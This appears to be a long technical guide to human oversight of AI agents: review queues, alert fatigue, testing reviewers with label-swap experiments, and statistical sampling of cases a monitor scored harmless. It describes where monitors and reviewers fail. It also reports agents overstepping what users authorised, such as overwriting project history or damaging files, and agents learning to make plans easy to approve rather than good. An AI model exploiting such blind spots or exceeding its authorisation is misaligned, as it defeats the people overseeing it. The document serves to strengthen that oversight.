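An operator has to decide how many cases each person reviews and for how long at a stretch. The most direct evidence on these choices is the Claude Code study, in which testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic concluded that people should approve fewer actions, while other researchers argue that reviewers need better support.

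### What the 1,053 testers did

Anthropic hired the testers, all paid professionals, through a research vendor. They worked in a coding environment set up for the study, where Claude Code asked their permission to run commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

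Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. The published counts show how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows that testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed (5%). Adding testers as a second check would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

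Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But tiredness can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed about 83% even at the start. If everyone had kept up the early rate, testers would have blocked about 17% overall instead of 13.6%. Anthropic doesn't report choosing the moment of the swap at random, so the testers who saw a late swap may have differed from the rest, perhaps by clicking faster.

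The results don't include a false alarm rate, so we can't tell what changed during a session. Suppose testers refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout, which is about how often Claude Code users reject permission prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% would then mean that their d′ dropped from 0.93 to 0.24, as if they had almost stopped reading. If their d′ stayed at 0.93, they must have become more reluctant to refuse anything, refusing only about 0.5% of harmless prompts by the end. A break might help in the first case, and clearer instructions about the harm a miss could do might help in the second.

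The 13.6% is a poor estimate of how much reviewers working through a queue would catch. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. The prompts also interrupted other work, whereas a reviewer's job is to read. In the chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people checked alarms much less when they had an extra task. The testers also saw no severity score, so the study doesn't show how a score would have affected them.

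### What Claude Code's users do

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect user approves 99.9% of them. Stronger evidence of carelessness is that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

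Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than commands. That may be true, but frequency isn't the only difference between plans and commands. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user can change it before work starts. Users may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design. Anthropic didn't test whether users notice dangerous steps in plans, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch them.

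The earlier comparison of flagged sessions, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, is even weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have kept manual approval. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety pipeline flagged. Suppose it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. At the reported rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would look safer among flagged sessions while causing more harm overall. A model also graded the sessions, and if it overlooks the same kinds of harm as the classifier, auto mode will look safer than it is.

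Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and so has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, says that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more code changes. But its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The August announcement still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

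Despite these problems, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough to be good evidence that bare permission prompts give little protection when people are busy with something else.

### Why people stop responding to alerts

Alert fatigue usually means that people respond less to alerts when they receive many of them. It has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effects of workload from those of repeated alerts. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, that software had shown to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative drop in the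 acceptance rate, which would take a rate of 20% to 14%. Acceptance was a further 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

This study compared different clinicians, so it doesn't prove that removing a reminder would make the same person accept more of the others. Ignoring a repeated reminder can also be sensible. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats of reminders they had already overridden, and many had presumably made up their minds the first time.

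Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitisation, in which people gradually stop noticing a familiar alert. Only one of six new reminders, a seasonal prompt about flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a fall. But they cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Something similar may be happening to people who review agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their earliest tenth of reviews and their latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers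 weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation for the fall in comments. But they didn't measure code quality, so they can't rule out that the agents improved and their code gave reviewers less to comment on.

Evidence on volume alone is more limited. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes a study of British hospitals. Nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported being less vigilant and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and busier wards may differ in other ways.

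Low precision is more clearly linked to people ignoring alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found that alerts had mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies. In some of the hospitals, staff switched alarms off. Hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also complained about bad timing, and quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else.

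Security analysts complain of alert fatigue too, but there is little experimental evidence about it. In Layman and Roden's experiment, for example, each person judged only 50 alerts, so the experiment can't show what happens over months of shifts.

Alerts can also be too hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Fewer prompts might have helped the first group, but users in the second could have approved a damaging command even after reading the prompt carefully.

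An operator can often tell the causes apart by looking at which cases reviewers handle badly:

| Cause | Likely pattern in the queue | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Reviewers rush cases in every tier when the backlog grows | Fewer cases per person |
| Repetition | They close flags that resemble ones they have closed before | Combining repeats into one case |
| Low precision | They dismiss one tier or type of flag but read others carefully | Improving the monitor or its filter |
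| Unclear cases | They read for a long time and still miss the violation | Showing what each command changed |
| Fatigue | Their verdicts change with time since the last break | Shorter sessions |

### Time on task in radiology

People detect less as a long watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Research on it began with radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. This work led to rules limiting how long people may screen airport baggage or cervical samples without a break.

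The largest study of professionals at work found no such decline. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 360 readers in England assessed the mammograms of about 1.07 million women. Readers set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. Their cancer detection rate stayed the same over as many as 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break. The share of women they called back fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Easier cases at the end can't explain this pattern, because in part of the data two readers worked through the same batch in opposite orders and both showed it.

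Norwegian readers also became quicker and raised fewer false alarms as a batch went on, but they missed more cancers. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, studied 2.9 million readings. Between the 10th and the 150th examination in a batch, the catch rate fell from 88.6% to 85.9%, and the false alarm rate fell from 5.2% to 4.1%. Those figures give a d′ of about 2.8 at both points, so the readers could still tell cancers from healthy breasts equally well. The criterion rose from 0.21 to 0.33, which means they needed more evidence before flagging a cancer. The study counted only cancers that at least one of the two readers had spotted, so the true catch rates were lower.

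Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers changed in the same way. At the start, they may have recalled women so readily that those they later stopped recalling had hardly any signs of cancer. A similar shift in a review queue would do modest harm. If reviewer A's criterion in the Medium tier rose from 0.24 to 0.36, her catch rate would fall from 79% to 76%.

Mammograms take about a minute to read, however, and transcripts may take half an hour. CT colonography, in which a radiologist scrolls through a scan of the whole bowel looking for growths called polyps, is a closer match. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, examined 5,191 scans. Radiologists spent an average of 30 minutes on each scan they judged normal. They found polyps, later confirmed, in 12.3% of the first scans they read each day but only 7.6% of the fifth and later ones.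 About 90% of the findings that doctors followed up proved correct, regardless of when in the day the radiologist read the scan. Radiologists who read more slowly also tended to find more.

This looks like fatigue, but the study included only seven radiologists, and some urgent scans may have been read first. The number of patients with polyps that nobody found is also unknown. The study is therefore much weaker evidence than the mammography research, though its task is more like reading a transcript. An operator shouldn't assume that reviewers can read long transcripts all day just because radiologists can read 200 mammograms without losing accuracy.

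### Automating approvals or supporting reviewers

Anthropic hands routine approvals to an automated check, and OpenAI's Auto-review takes a similar approach. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) quotes security experts at the Black Hat conference who also doubt that a person should approve everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the usual argument that a team that reviews every action equally has less time for each one as the number of actions grows. It cites an experiment in which sending people only selected cases caught about 15% more than reviewing everything, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

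In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers should treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the abilities of agents. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are when it fails. They recommend breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and screens that make people think before they approve. They also warn of a feedback loop in which agents trained on the approvals of tired people may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than good ones.

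The paper answers three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a web page is much easier than following an agent through a long series of actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.
- **Better tools will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but say that no screen can make up for exhausting shifts or a reviewer who lacks the right skills.
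- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They answer that nobody has shown this, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now.

The reply about tools has some experimental support. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a better display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly improved their accuracy. This is also a reason for caution about Mitchell and colleagues' proposals, several of which depend on better displays. They don't test their proposals together, and much of their evidence about lost skills comes from people using AI for other work, such as writing essays.

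Supporters of automation can point out that testers missed 83% of dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so rest alone wouldn't solve most of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that the testers had only bare prompts, with none of the support they recommend. The study therefore shows only how badly people do with poor tools.

In practice the two sides overlap. Mitchell and colleagues would let software check anything that doesn't require judgement, and auto mode returns to manual approval after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. They differ mainly over who should judge whether the user authorised an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite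 the project's history. A person who knows the project might do better on such cases if she doesn't have to find them among hundreds of harmless ones.

One experiment suggests that involving people more isn't enough on its own. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements, which differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. The agents took fewer problematic actions when people worked from a plan. But people with plans weren't correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it was visible. Interviews suggested that people stepped in when they could see that a particular moment called for their judgement.

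Neither side has shown how reviewers change over the long term when software handles the easy cases. They may stay alert because more of what they see matters, or they may lose the feel for ordinary behaviour that helps them spot something odd. To test this, researchers could follow two groups of reviewers for months, one seeing only hard cases and one seeing a mixture, then give both the same transcripts. For now, an operator who automates approvals could keep some ordinary cases in each reviewer's work.

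### Choosing how many cases to read

In the running example, reviewing 500 transcripts a week at half an hour each takes 250 hours. In the same time, the operator could have reviewers read 1,000 transcripts at 15 minutes each. The additional 500 would all be Medium cases, and they would raise the number of violations that reach a reviewer from 31.6 to about 34.6. If reviewers catch 80% of violations when they take half an hour, they find 25.3 a week. At the faster pace, they would need to catch at least 73% to find as many.

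The operator could instead spend all 250 hours on the 230 High cases, which allows 65 minutes for each. Only 30 violations would reach a reviewer, so she would need to catch 84% of them to break even. That requires an improvement of only four percentage points, with twice the reading time per case. Nobody has measured how a reviewer's catch rate depends on reading time, but an operator can find out by giving reviewers different amounts of time to read cases with known answers.

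A target for cases per hour can worsen reviews if reviewers' pay or standing depends on meeting it. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, said that staff with an incentive to hurry will probably defer to the AI. It is safer to set a maximum number of cases per day than a minimum.

### Breaks and rotation

Obaro and colleagues suggest that radiologists read no more than four colonography scans in a row, then take a half-hour break, which allows about eight scans in a four-hour session. This is a reasonable starting point for transcripts that take about as long to read. With one such session each workday, a reviewer reads 40 transcripts a week, and a team needs 13 reviewers to read 500. Reviewers would have the rest of the day for follow-up and other work.

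Reviewers should also be free to stop sooner. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of airport screeners in which those who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many test items as those limited to 20 minutes. They oppose compulsory breaks in breast screening because mammogram readers in England came back from breaks more willing to recall healthy women for further tests. In a queue where a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, being more willing to flag items might be an advantage.

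Rotating reviewers addresses changes in them over weeks rather than hours. Yu and colleagues recommend that no one person review too large a share of agents' code, though they didn't test whether this helps. Rotating people too freely would waste their expertise. An operator could instead alternate reviewers between reading transcripts and doing the same kind of technical work without AI, which would also keep their skills in use.

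### Grouping flags and approving plans

If an agent triggers the same flag 30 times in one session, the reviewer should probably see one case with a count of 30. This removes the kind of repeated alert that clinicians in the study by Ancker and colleagues often ignored. But the software should group only actions that do the same thing to the same target, so that one deleted database isn't hidden among 29 deleted scratch files.

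Plans can group different actions, and the 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to use them. But an agent may not follow its plan. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) calls the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

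Software can compare the agent's actions with the plan and flag the differences. In the backup example, the user might approve a plan to correct the script, run it and check the result. The plan doesn't mention permissions, so widening access to the folder would raise a flag even if the command looked ordinary. The reviewer could then focus on whether the repair needed that change. This works only if plans are specific, because a plan to "fix any access problems" would cover almost anything.

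### Warning signs

Falling reading time and an approval rate near 100% are obvious but fallible signs that reviewers have stopped paying attention. English mammogram readers became about 25% faster during a session without missing more cancers. Elapsed time can also rise without reviewers spending longer reading. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between submitting code and reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code spent longer waiting.

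Reading time is more informative when compared with the length and difficulty of the case. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers take longer over complex cases and ask for more information when the stakes are high. A reviewer who spends four minutes on every transcript, whether it has 20 actions or 400, probably isn't reading the long ones.

The operator should judge approval rates separately for each tier, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.4% of Medium cases but only 87% of High ones. Yu and colleagues recommend a second look whenever someone approves a long run of cases, and how long a run should trigger one also depends on the tier. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of violations and never raises a false alarm. She has about a 4% chance of approving all of any given 30 consecutive High cases, so a run that long warrants a second look in the High tier, but the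 operator should expect it in the Medium tier.

Busy reviewers can also be ineffective, as the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues showed. The best use of warning signs is therefore to decide whose cases a colleague should reread. Mitchell and colleagues caution that tracking reviewers this way is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to score well on the measure. For example, if managers penalise short reading times, reviewers can simply leave transcripts open for longer.

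## Testing the reviewers and sampling the cases scored harmless

High agreement between reviewers and the monitor can mean that both are right or that the reviewers are just copying the score, so the agreement rate alone is not enough to check reviewers.

Suppose a monitor is right about 90 of 100 test cases. A careful reviewer who is right 95% of the time, and who makes mistakes independently of the monitor, agrees with it on about 86 cases (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86). A reviewer who copies every score agrees on all 100. Judged by agreement with the monitor, the copier looks better, even though she corrects none of its ten mistakes and the careful reviewer corrects nine or ten.

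Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much suggestions can raise agreement. In their main experiment, groups of five people labelled the themes in 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York. Without help, a majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. When other groups saw those labels as suggestions, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them. The share of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five people rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Agreement between two reviewers is therefore also weak evidence if both have seen the same score. People answered simple questions about the task correctly about as often with suggestions as without, so an attention check would not have revealed the change.

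Expertise doesn't reliably prevent reviewers from being swayed by automated suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they saw its suggestions. They were labelling themes in conversations, which have no definite right answer, so some of the suggestions may have improved the labels. But in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), clinicians mostly recognised wrong labels that software had suggested. Operators need cases with known answers to find out whether their own reviewers recognise wrong scores or defer to them.

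### Running a label-swap test

A label-swap test measures how much the displayed tier changes a reviewer's verdict on the same kind of case. It has five steps:

1. Collect seeded cases, about half of them violations. People who haven't seen any scores should settle the right answers beforehand.
2. Have software choose the displayed tier, "High" or "Low", at random. Each label should go to half of the violations and half of the harmless cases, and some reviewers should see a given case as High while others see it as Low.
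3. Shuffle the queue and hide the monitor's explanations, because a worrying one would look odd beside "Low".
4. Let reviewers judge the seeded cases among their real ones.
5. Compare the catch rate and false alarm rate under each label.

Since the software chose the labels at random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the label. Suppose one reviewer gets these invented results:

| Displayed tier | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
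|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Low | 50% | 8% | 1.41 | 0.70 |

The label shifted her criterion by 0.86 but barely changed her discrimination, so more training in reading transcripts probably wouldn't help. Hiding the tier might help, or clearly telling her how bad a miss would be.

The shift in her criterion doesn't show that she reasons badly. By the earlier formula for the best criterion, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.4 who took the tiers at face value would shift her criterion by about 5.4 between High and Low, and would report almost nothing in Low. The tested reviewer's shift is a problem because the operator has people read Low cases to find the monitor's mistakes, and she misses half of them. A third group of cases, with no label, would show whether "High" makes her readier to report, "Low" makes her more reluctant, or both.

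The test needs a lot of violations. To tell a catch rate of p₁ from one of p₂, the number of violations needed under each label is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). Telling 80% from 60% takes 82 violations under each label. A drop from 80% to 50%, as in the table, takes only 39.

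If the larger test includes as many harmless cases as violations, it requires 328 readings, about two-thirds of the 500 reviews the team does each week. Over eight weeks, that is 41 readings a week. This tests the team as a whole, and testing one reviewer to the same standard would take 328 readings by her alone. The formula assumes that verdicts are independent, so a test in which several reviewers judge the same transcripts needs more readings.

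A test of this size measures a change in criterion more precisely than a change in d′. If the results in the table came from 82 violations and 82 harmless cases under each label, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 1.18 for the change in criterion and from about −0.60 to 0.68 for the change in d′. The operator could be confident that the label moved the reviewer's criterion but couldn't rule out a sizeable change in her discrimination.

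Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment close to this design in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, the first without AI and the others with results that supposedly came from AI programs. The researchers had made up these results and made 12 of them wrong on purpose. Four of the wrong results labeled X-rays that showed lung cancer "Normal". Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the false result, depending on how the researchers presented it. The other eight labeled healthy X-rays "Abnormal", and false alarms on these rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%.

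The analysis covered only five radiologists, and the session without AI always came first. The researchers also didn't randomise which cases got a false result. But the radiologists read the same images, so the label is a more likely cause than case difficulty.

### Showing false labels safely

A label-swap test involves deceiving its participants. Bernstein and colleagues told the radiologists that the study was evaluating several AI programs. An ethics board had approved the procedure, the X-rays were several years old, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. They excluded one radiologist from the analysis for suspecting the real purpose.

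Employees can't refuse as easily as volunteers can, and they may fear that the results will affect their jobs. An operator could tell reviewers beforehand that software will choose the tier at random on some seeded cases, ask for their agreement, and report results only for the team as a whole. The advance notice could make reviewers warier of every tier and so shrink the effect that the test is meant to measure. The reduction may be small, since warnings about AI mistakes barely changed radiologists' verdicts in the experiments by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues.

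The operator should never change the tier on a real case. A false "Low" could leave a harmful agent running, and a false "High" could lead a reviewer to suspend an agent that someone needs. Seeded cases also need safeguards, because a reviewer may act before she saves a verdict. If she tries to suspend the agent or message its user, the software should block the action and reveal that the case is a test. It should also keep her verdict out of the training data.

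After the reviewer saves her verdict on a seeded case, the software can still reveal that the case was seeded, but it should withhold the answer and the real tier until the whole test is over. Otherwise she would soon learn that cases marked "Low" are often violations, which is true in the test but not in the queue.

Operators can avoid false labels by randomly showing or hiding the monitor's real tier on seeded cases. If those cases include transcripts that the monitor scored wrongly, comparing reviews done with and without the tier shows how much the monitor's actual mistakes mislead reviewers. This is the better test unless the monitor makes too few mistakes to study, which is the main case where false labels are useful.

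### What flagged cases can't reveal

Testing reviewers doesn't show how many violations never reach them. In the running example, reviewers who read every High case and 270 Medium ones find at most about 31.6 of the week's 50 violations, 30 of them in High. An operator who counted only those would conclude that High contained 95% of all violations (30 ÷ 31.6), when the true figure is 60% (30 ÷ 50).

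Medical researchers call this error "verification bias". It arises when people learn the true answer mostly for cases that a test has flagged. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among people who had biopsies, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. If the same proportions hold for everyone scanned, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan catches only about 57% of cancers.

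The same correction helps in the review queue. Reviewers read 270 of the 2,011 Medium cases, so each violation they find there represents about 7.4 in the whole tier, and the tier's estimated total is 12. That lowers the High tier's estimated share of violations from 95% to 71%. The true share is 60%, and to reach that figure the operator also has to know about the eight violations in the Low tier.

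*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how good a faulty monitor can look when people check only its flags. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. When it chose "remote", the posting's text supported that label about 95% of the time. But it missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote. Nobody could have caught all of these by reading, since about half of the missed postings Farahat checked had no information about where people would work.

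The model also tended to miss remote jobs when a long posting mentioned remote work only once, and to catch them when a short posting mentioned it at the top. It missed 45% of the shortest fifth of remote postings and 63% of the longest fifth. A monitor may have similar trouble with one bad command in the middle of a long transcript, so an audit that skipped long transcripts to save time could skip the ones where the monitor misses the most.

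Checking unflagged cases can greatly change an estimated error rate. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), people first checked only the images in the ImageNet dataset that an algorithm had flagged as probably mislabelled, which suggested that 6% of the labels were wrong. When experts also checked a sample of unflagged images, the estimate rose to nearly 20%.

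### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read n random Low cases and find no violations. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule is easy to use but requires many reviews. Bounding the violation rate in Low at 0.1% takes 3,000 clean reviews, or the team's entire review budget for six weeks. At the earlier plan's pace of 49 random Low reviews a week, it takes more than a year, and the model or the monitor may have changed by then. Low contains 97,759 cases a week, so a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 98 missed violations, nearly twice the week's true total in all three tiers. Showing that Low contained fewer than eight violations in a given week would take more than 30,000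 clean reviews.

In Farahat's audit, the largest group of unflagged postings contained 28,500 records, and none of the 336 checked was remote. Under the rule, the share of remote jobs in that group was therefore below 0.9%, which still allows up to about 250 of them.

The rule also assumes reviewers recognise every violation. If they catch 80%, the bound after 3,000 clean reviews rises to 0.125%, or about 122 violations. If a "Low" label cuts their catch rate to 50%, as in the swap test, the bound is 0.2%, or about 196. Hiding the tier could therefore lower the bound as much as reading 1,800 more cases. At a false alarm rate of 8%, reviewers would also wrongly flag about 240 of the 3,000 cases, and someone would have to reread those before calling the sample clean.

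In a sample of 3,000 from the Low tier, each violation found stands for about 33 in the tier. Finding one violation instead of none would lower the operator's estimate of the share of all violations in the High tier from 71% to 40%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example. If two of the 40 people with normal scans and biopsies had cancer, the corrected catch rate would be 77%, but if only one did, it would be 87%. They conclude that standard corrections are inadequate when a study finds few missed cases. An operator should therefore report the range of plausible catch rates along with the best estimate.

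### Choosing which Low cases to read

A plain random sample wastes most of its reviews on transcripts where little could have gone wrong. In a stratified sample, the operator divides the tier into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Useful strata might include transcripts where the agent used a password, accessed a live system or worked for an unusually long time.

A monitor's scores can define strata for sampling even if they are poorly calibrated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped language models' answers by the models' stated confidence. Most of the models were overconfident, but the estimates of their accuracy were still sound because the method samples randomly within each group and uses each group's known size. Poor scores make the estimates less precise for a given sample size, but they don't introduce bias.

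The next choice is how many cases to read from each stratum. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, makes the sample from each stratum proportional to

size of the stratum × standard deviation within it.

Neyman allocation divides reviews among strata in proportion to each stratum's size times its standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) when p is the share of violations in the stratum. Suppose 5,000 Low transcripts involve passwords or live systems and contain six of the tier's eight violations, while the other 92,759 contain two. Neyman allocation then assigns about 860 of 3,000 reviews to the small stratum, compared with about 150 under proportional allocation. Reviewers would find about 1.1 violations on average instead of 0.25. The standard error of the estimated total would fall from about 16 to 11, which is still more than the eight violations in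 the tier.

This allocation is worse for proving that violations are rare. If all 3,000 reviews found no violations, the upper bound would be about 130 violations, compared with 98 for the proportional sample, because the operator read less of the large stratum. Choi and colleagues point out a similar conflict, in which the allocation with the smallest variance doesn't give the tightest guarantee under their worst-case formula. The operator should decide beforehand whether the aim is to estimate the number of misses or to set an upper bound on it.

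Neyman's formula also uses the violation rates that the audit is meant to discover. Farahat's solution is to read a pilot sample of 150 to 300 records first and use it to plan a second, larger round. If the pilot finds nothing in a stratum, the formula would assign that stratum no more reviews, even though its true rate is unknown, so Farahat sets the error rate there at the rule-of-three bound instead of zero. In simulated audits with the weaker of two labels, Neyman allocation reduced the variance of one main estimate by 21% to 42% compared with proportional allocation.

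Taking the same number of cases from every stratum is usually a mistake when the strata differ greatly in size. With 200 human labels, Choi and colleagues' estimates of one model's accuracy were typically off by 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under an ideal Neyman allocation. Neyman allocation improved little on proportional allocation because the model was wrong on about a fifth of questions. It should help more when violations are rare and concentrated in a few strata.

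### Weighting cases by their chance of selection

If some cases are more likely than others to enter the sample, the operator has to correct for that. A case with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten cases, so

estimated violations = sum of 1 ÷ (chance of selection) over the violations found.

In the Neyman example, a violation found in the small stratum counts as about 5.8 violations, and one found in the large stratum counts as about 43. If the operator divided violations found by cases read, the tier's violation rate would look more than four times as high as it is, because the sample over-represents risky transcripts by design.

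Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of being selected. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers software that advises doctors against ordering a laboratory test when it is confident of the result. If doctors always comply, nobody learns whether the software was right in those cases. If they sometimes ignore it, one could try to estimate how often, but their choices probably depend on patient details missing from the records. The paper instead uses a random number generator to select some cases, each with a known probability. In a review queue, software should likewise select the Low cases at random and record each one's chance of selection. Reviewers shouldn't pick the cases themselves or replace long ones.

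An operator who recalculates the estimate every Friday and ends the audit once it looks good will be overconfident, because an ordinary 95% interval is valid for only one planned check. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often people check them. The method also lets operators use past audits to direct later reviews towards large, uncertain strata.

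### Reading the sample blind

Farahat's readers didn't see the model's label or the job's salary. This rule came after a first round in which the salary was visible. When a person reread those 200 postings without it, the link between salary and the verdict "remote" was only about a third as strong. The difference is suggestive rather than conclusive, but a severity score could easily have a larger effect than a salary, because the score is itself a verdict.

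Hiding information can also remove evidence. Farahat's first version deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, which in 6% to 12% of postings also removed the statement that the job was remote. Software that hides a monitor's comments should leave the agent's messages and commands in place.

A person and a language model each read the job postings independently and quoted the phrase that decided their classification. They agreed on only 67% to 73% of postings before settling their differences. Most disagreements were about what counted as remote, such as whether a job with some office days qualified. They applied one written rule to all such cases. Reviewers of agent transcripts need a similar rule for cases where it is unclear whether an action was permitted, because otherwise the estimated number of misses will depend on who reads the sample.

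The official answers to seeded cases can also be wrong. Of the postings that the model had apparently mislabelled as remote, 86% were remote according to their own text, but the employer had not ticked the box. When several good reviewers disagree with the official answer to a seeded case, the operator should check the answer before blaming the reviewers.

### Adding a second monitor

A second monitor can search the Low tier far faster than people can. Suppose it flags half of the violations there and 1% of the harmless cases. It then flags about 980 cases, four of them violations. Reviewers who read all 980 would find 50 times as many violations as they would in a random sample of the same size.

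The second monitor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, so it should use a different model and different instructions, and shouldn't see the first monitor's score. If the two were independent, reviewers could also use their overlap to estimate how many violations both had missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 30 violations that the first monitor rated High and 25 that the second flagged, and 15 are on both lists. The second monitor caught half of the 30 violations the first caught, so it presumably caught half of all violations, which gives a total of 50. Together the monitors caught 40, so both missed about 10.

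In practice, violations easy for one monitor to detect are probably easy for the other. If 20 of the 25 were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 37.5, even if the true number were 50. The operator should therefore treat the result as a probable minimum and keep reading some cases that both monitors passed.

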